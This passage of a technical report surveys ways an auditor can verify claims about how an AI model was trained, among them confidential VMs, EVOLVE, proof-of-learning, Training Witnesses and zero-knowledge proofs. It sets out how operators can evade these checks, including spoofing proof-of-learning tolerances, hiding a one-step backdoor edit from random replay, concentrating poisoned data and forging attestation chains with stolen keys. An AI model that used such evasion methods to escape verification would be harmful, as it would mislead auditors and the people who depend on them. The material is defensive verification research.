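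The paper finds three other methods sound under mild assumptions. Someone can get the model to reproduce identifiable passages of the data, or the data's owner can watermark the data or plant canaries in it beforehand. A canary is a random string added only to reveal whether a model was trained on the data. Suppose a rival insurer picks one of 1,000 equally likely numbers at random and hides it in its confidential files. If the insurance company's model was trained without access to the files, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it assigns that number a higher probability than the other 999. This test works only if the rival planted the number before the theft, and most data owners will not have done so.

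Even a very large penalty does little to deter a company from hiding a few hundred undeclared records if the chance of discovery is close to zero, as it may be for so few records. The threat of penalties may also lead companies to make vaguer claims. It is much harder to prove that a company did not do "rigorous filtering" than that it used a dataset it had specifically ruled out, so the auditor should insist on specific statements.

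An honest company may also sign a false claim in good faith if a rogue employee has altered the model. Holding the company liable would give it a reason to adopt two-person approval and the other safeguards, but customers would have relied on the altered model before then.

Finally, someone has to be able to impose the penalty. Choi and colleagues mention countries that are developing militarily significant AI systems and do not trust each other's claims about them. A signed statement from one government to another would be a useful record of what the first had promised, but no court could penalize that government for lying.

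## What evidence does not depend on the operator's honesty?

An auditor can get evidence that does not depend on the operator's honesty either from protected hardware or by checking the training computation itself. Protected hardware keeps the operator away from the job, and a check on the computation tests whether the declared steps produced the weights. In both cases the auditor has to trust something else instead:

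| Evidence | Claims it can support | What the auditor trusts instead |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential VM with no administrator inside | Script, hyperparameters, dataset and checkpoint | The chip makers and the VM's software |
| Random replay of training steps | The same four, unless the tampering fits into a few steps | The program that records and replays the steps |
| A mathematical proof of every step | The same four | Cryptography |
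| A mathematical proof of a test score | Evaluation results | Cryptography |

None of this evidence covers training the company did elsewhere, so its claims about other data and total compute still depend largely on the company's honesty.

### Root inside a confidential VM

Suppose the insurance company moves its job into a confidential VM with the GPUs in confidential mode, which shuts out the host's administrator. The company still chooses the software inside the VM. If that software allows logins, the company's administrator can have root access there and tamper with the job just as on an ordinary server, because the CPU protects the VM only from what is outside it.

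The CPU's signed report would not reveal any of this. It covers the software the VM started with, plus any hashes that programs inside the VM have added. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this a static snapshot and points out that it misses attacks on running programs inside the VM. Measured boot has the same gap on an ordinary server.

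An image with no login removes the easiest way into the VM, but an attacker can still get in through a software flaw. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite known flaws in PyTorch, in TensorFlow (another training library) and in pickle, a Python file format for saved models. An attacker who exploited one could replace the weights after the VM had hashed them.

Drawing the boundary around a single program leaves less room for tampering. Intel's older SGX technology does this and leaves the operating system outside, so even the root user cannot change the program's memory. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes Laminator, which trains small models this way and signs a statement linking each one to its dataset, architecture and configuration. This added at most 0.32% to training time. However, SGX cannot run large language models efficiently,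 because they need a GPU. The same research group therefore built PAL\*M around confidential VMs, which put the operating system and any root user back inside the boundary.

### How EVOLVE monitors a running program

In November 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues presented EVOLVE, which collects evidence while a program runs inside a confidential VM. The evidence is meant to show that a requested operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. EVOLVE adapts this idea, called proof of execution, from research on microcontrollers.

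Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the program so that most memory writes and all indirect calls go through a monitor. An indirect call is a jump to a function whose address the program computes as it runs, and attackers often try to redirect such jumps. The monitor is part of the VM's firmware, which the CPU measures at launch, so a verifier can confirm that the monitor is the expected one.

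Take a VM that holds two models, A and B, and a user who asks for an answer from A:

1. The monitor stores the user's input and marks A as the only operation that may write the output.
2. Each time the program tries to write to memory, the monitor checks both the destination and which code made the request.
3. If B's code tries to write the output, the monitor blocks it and sets a flag to 0. It does the same if any code tries to overwrite the input, the monitor or the flags.
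4. When A finishes, the monitor ties the input, the output and four flags to a report that the hardware signs.

Four flags show whether A started, whether it finished, and whether the monitor detected a forbidden write or a forbidden call. The verifier accepts the answer only if all four flags equal 1. The researchers proved mathematically that the functions making these decisions meet their specifications, but they did not verify the rest of the monitor. The monitor identifies only which operation a write came from, so it would not detect a wrong value that A's own code wrote.

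With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long as normal for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown is greatest for programs that write often and compute little between writes.

These figures are for finished models answering requests, and the researchers did not test training. A training step for the insurance model updates three billion weights. The GPU makes those writes, and EVOLVE cannot detect them. If a CPU made them instead and sent them through the monitor one at a time, the checks would take about 25 minutes per step, compared with 18 seconds for the whole step now. The working copy of the insurance model's weights is also about 200 times the size of the largest model tested, which took up 29 MB.

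EVOLVE also avoids the problem of root inside the VM by running its programs directly on the firmware, with no kernel and therefore no root account. Training on a GPU would bring the kernel back, because NVIDIA's driver needs one. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave kernels and GPUs to future work, so the auditor of the insurance model could not use EVOLVE today.

### Proof-of-learning and how it failed

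An auditor who cannot rely on the machine can check its arithmetic. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a trainer save the weights at regular intervals and record which data it used between them. A verifier then starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one, and accepts the result if

d(W_saved, W_repeated) < δ

Here d is the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance that allows for rounding. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates, on the theory that a false record would contain abrupt jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much work as training, because a cheater would have to run gradient descent backwards from the finished weights. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, but an auditor could use the same record to test a provenance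 claim.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) shows how a cheater can exploit the tolerance by inventing intermediate weights and then altering the training data until each step appears to lead to the next. Say a cheater wants to pretend that training moved a weight from 1 to 3. The cheater invents 200 steps of 0.01 and supplies data that produces almost no gradient. When the verifier repeats a step, the weight barely moves, so it ends up about 0.01 from the saved value. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.02 will accept every step.

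In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce one of Zhang's attacks, and found that a verifier could stop another by requiring more frequent checkpoints. They then built attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation that Zhang's did. One weakness they identified is that the verifier repeats only the largest updates, so a cheater who knows this can make those genuine and fake the rest. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

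Choi and colleagues set the broader goal of a "Proof-of-Training-Data", any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Their tests caught every attack then published against proof-of-learning, but were much weaker at detecting data a trainer secretly adds.

### What Training Witnesses records

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses, published in September 2026, to catch added data as well. It picks the steps to repeat at random instead of choosing the largest updates. At each step, the system does the following:

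1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
2. The GPU performs the step, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The system hashes the record and uses the result to decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier state, performs the declared step again and compares the results.
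5. It signs the record and adds it to a chain.

The trainer has to commit to a step's result before learning whether the system will replay that step, so it cannot behave honestly only on the steps that get replayed. The replay runs on the trainer's own GPUs during the job. The auditor only has to check the finished chain, which an ordinary CPU can do.

The system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns and hashes the smaller result, because hashing billions of weights in full at every step would be slow. A change to the weights will almost always change the hash, unless someone has designed the change to cancel out in the multiplication.

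The chain also contains short hashes of every stretch of training text above a minimum length. An auditor can use these to check whether a particular test question appeared in the run. This gives some support to the company's evaluation results and to its claim that this job used no other data.

### The chance of catching an altered step

With a 1% replay rate, the system would repeat about 60 of the insurance job's 6,000 steps. A single altered step escapes replay 99% of the time. The chance that k altered steps all escape is

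P = 0.99^k

| Tampering | Altered steps | Chance that all escape replay |
|---|---|---|
| One edit to the weights | 1 | 99% |
| 250 swapped records, packed into four batches of 64 | 4 | 96% |
| One hour with a changed loss | 200 | 13% |
| 250 swapped records, scattered at random | about 245 | 9% |
| Five hours with a changed loss | 1,000 | 0.004% |

Random replay is therefore good at catching long interference and poor at catching a brief change.

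Replay alone would also miss any change made between steps. An operator could run every step correctly but edit the weights in GPU memory after step 3,000 and before step 3,001. Replaying either step would give the recorded result. Linked commitments would catch the edit, because the fingerprint at the end of one step must match the fingerprint at the start of the next. The auditor would see the mismatch even if the system had replayed neither step. The same check would expose an operator who edited a saved checkpoint and restarted the job from it.

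The operator can avoid breaking the links by making the edit during step 3,000. The edited weights would then be recorded as that step's result, and step 3,001 would start from the same weights, so every link would hold. Only a replay of step 3,000 would expose the edit, and there is a 1% chance that the step is replayed. A 95% chance of catching a single altered step would require replaying 95% of all steps, which would nearly double the computing. This is a serious weakness because model-editing methods can plant a backdoor with one edit.

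### The soundness theorem and the tests

Liu and Sharma prove that if a single altered step escapes detection with probability at most e, then a false record with k altered steps passes with probability at most e^k. For a change to the optimizer's state, e is 99% at a 1% replay rate.

The guarantee is weaker for a change to the weights designed to preserve the fingerprint. When the system replays a step with such a change, the fingerprints match, and the system then compares only one randomly chosen weight exactly. If the change affects 2% of the weights, e rises to 99.98%, and the probability that 200 such steps all escape detection is up to 96%.

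That worst case may be hard to achieve. The system detected every reported attempt to change a 100-million-weight model's answers to chosen text while keeping its fingerprint the same.

In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the whole system detected inserted, removed and substituted text almost every time, at the amounts that earlier studies had found necessary for poisoning. However, the tests spread the false data evenly over the run, which makes it easier for random replay to catch. An operator who packed the same data into a few steps would be much more likely to escape detection, although poison concentrated this way might not plant a backdoor as reliably.

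On the 2-billion-weight model, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, the insurance job would take nearly 36 hours instead of 30. Many companies would find this acceptable.

### What root access does to Training Witnesses

The theorem assumes that the attestor, the program that records and signs each step, works correctly. In the fast version that Liu and Sharma tested, the attestor runs on the trainer's own machine, and its code is obfuscated (scrambled to hide the signing keys). They assume that a trainer with user-level control cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code, or modify it without breaking the chain.

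That assumption is much harder to justify when the operator has root access, because they can pause the attestor and read or change its memory. They can also change the kernel and the GPU driver, which the attestor relies on to monitor the training job. Obfuscation makes it harder to work out what to change, but no hardware prevents the change. Part of the attestor also runs in the same Python interpreter as the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection there as "best-effort".

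An operator who recovered the signing keys could forge a chain for a run that never happened. Every fingerprint would match the next, and the record would show successful replays at the right rate. The theorem would not protect against this, because it assumes the attestor reports what really happened.

Liu and Sharma asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to forge a valid record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise rather than a full professional audit, and they do not claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. A company with skilled engineers, root access and several months would be a much stronger attacker.

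On an ordinary server, the auditor therefore relies on the operator being unskilled rather than honest, which is more reasonable with a rogue employee than with a dishonest company.

Running the whole job in a confidential VM with no administrator would be a natural way to protect the attestor. Putting only the attestor there would not be enough, because the operator would still control the attestor's view of the GPU. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces obfuscation with cryptographic proofs that the attestor ran correctly, but their overhead figures do not apply to it.

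### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private data. Garg, Goel and colleagues defined a version for machine learning in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The prover commits to a dataset and a finished model, then proves that running the declared training algorithm on that dataset produces that model.

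Such proofs are possible because checking a result can take much less work than producing it. Training proofs use more elaborate methods, but a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows the idea. To test a claim that A × B = C for three matrices, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let the prover claim that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 3), A(Br) and Cr both equal (104, 236), so the check passes. If the prover had changed the 43 to 44, Cr would be (104, 238) and the check would fail. Some choices of r can miss an error, so the verifier repeats the check with new ones. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while one check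 takes about 50 million.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists the tampering its proof rules out, including using a record from outside the permitted data, skipping or reordering updates, and changing hyperparameters. Each would violate an equation in the proof, and root access does not change whether an equation holds. An operator who tampered in one of these ways would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes verification.

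The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove a single fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the insurance company's 30-hour job on the same hardware would take almost three and a half years. The real figure could be higher, because the reported steps used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights.

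Proving is slow partly because it uses whole-number arithmetic that GPUs were not built to do quickly. The numbers can be 256 bits long, compared with the 16 bits common in training. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model, this means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

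#### Proving a test score instead

A proof takes much less computation if it covers only the finished model's performance. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, then proves the score that those exact weights achieve. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. Proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

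The auditor of the insurance model could write new questions about policy exclusions after the company had committed to a model. The company could not then train on those questions or substitute a better model for the test, so the score would no longer depend on the company's honesty. But the proof would not show which script or dataset produced the model, and the test would miss a hidden backdoor unless one of the questions triggered it.

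### Evidence from outside the training machine

A trainer who produces all the records can invent a consistent set for a calculation that never took place. To prevent this, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the auditor install its own device on the network between the training servers to hash the data they exchange. The auditor would later pick steps at random, and the trainer would have to prove that the declared training produced the recorded traffic. Root access to the servers would not let an operator change hashes held on the auditor's device.

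Earlier proofs replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so they cover a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the GPU's actual arithmetic, which requires training to repeat bit for bit. They report that this requirement slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight GPUs.

They estimate the trainer's total overhead at about 2% to 10% of training, not counting proof generation, but nobody has built the system yet. They think a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems.

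*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, also relies on network devices to collect evidence. Its main plan is to repeat random samples of the work on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative in case they become practical.

Network devices are best suited to large training runs that use many servers. They cannot detect data moving between GPUs inside one server. The insurance company's eight GPUs are all in one server, so the auditor's device would record almost nothing about the training.
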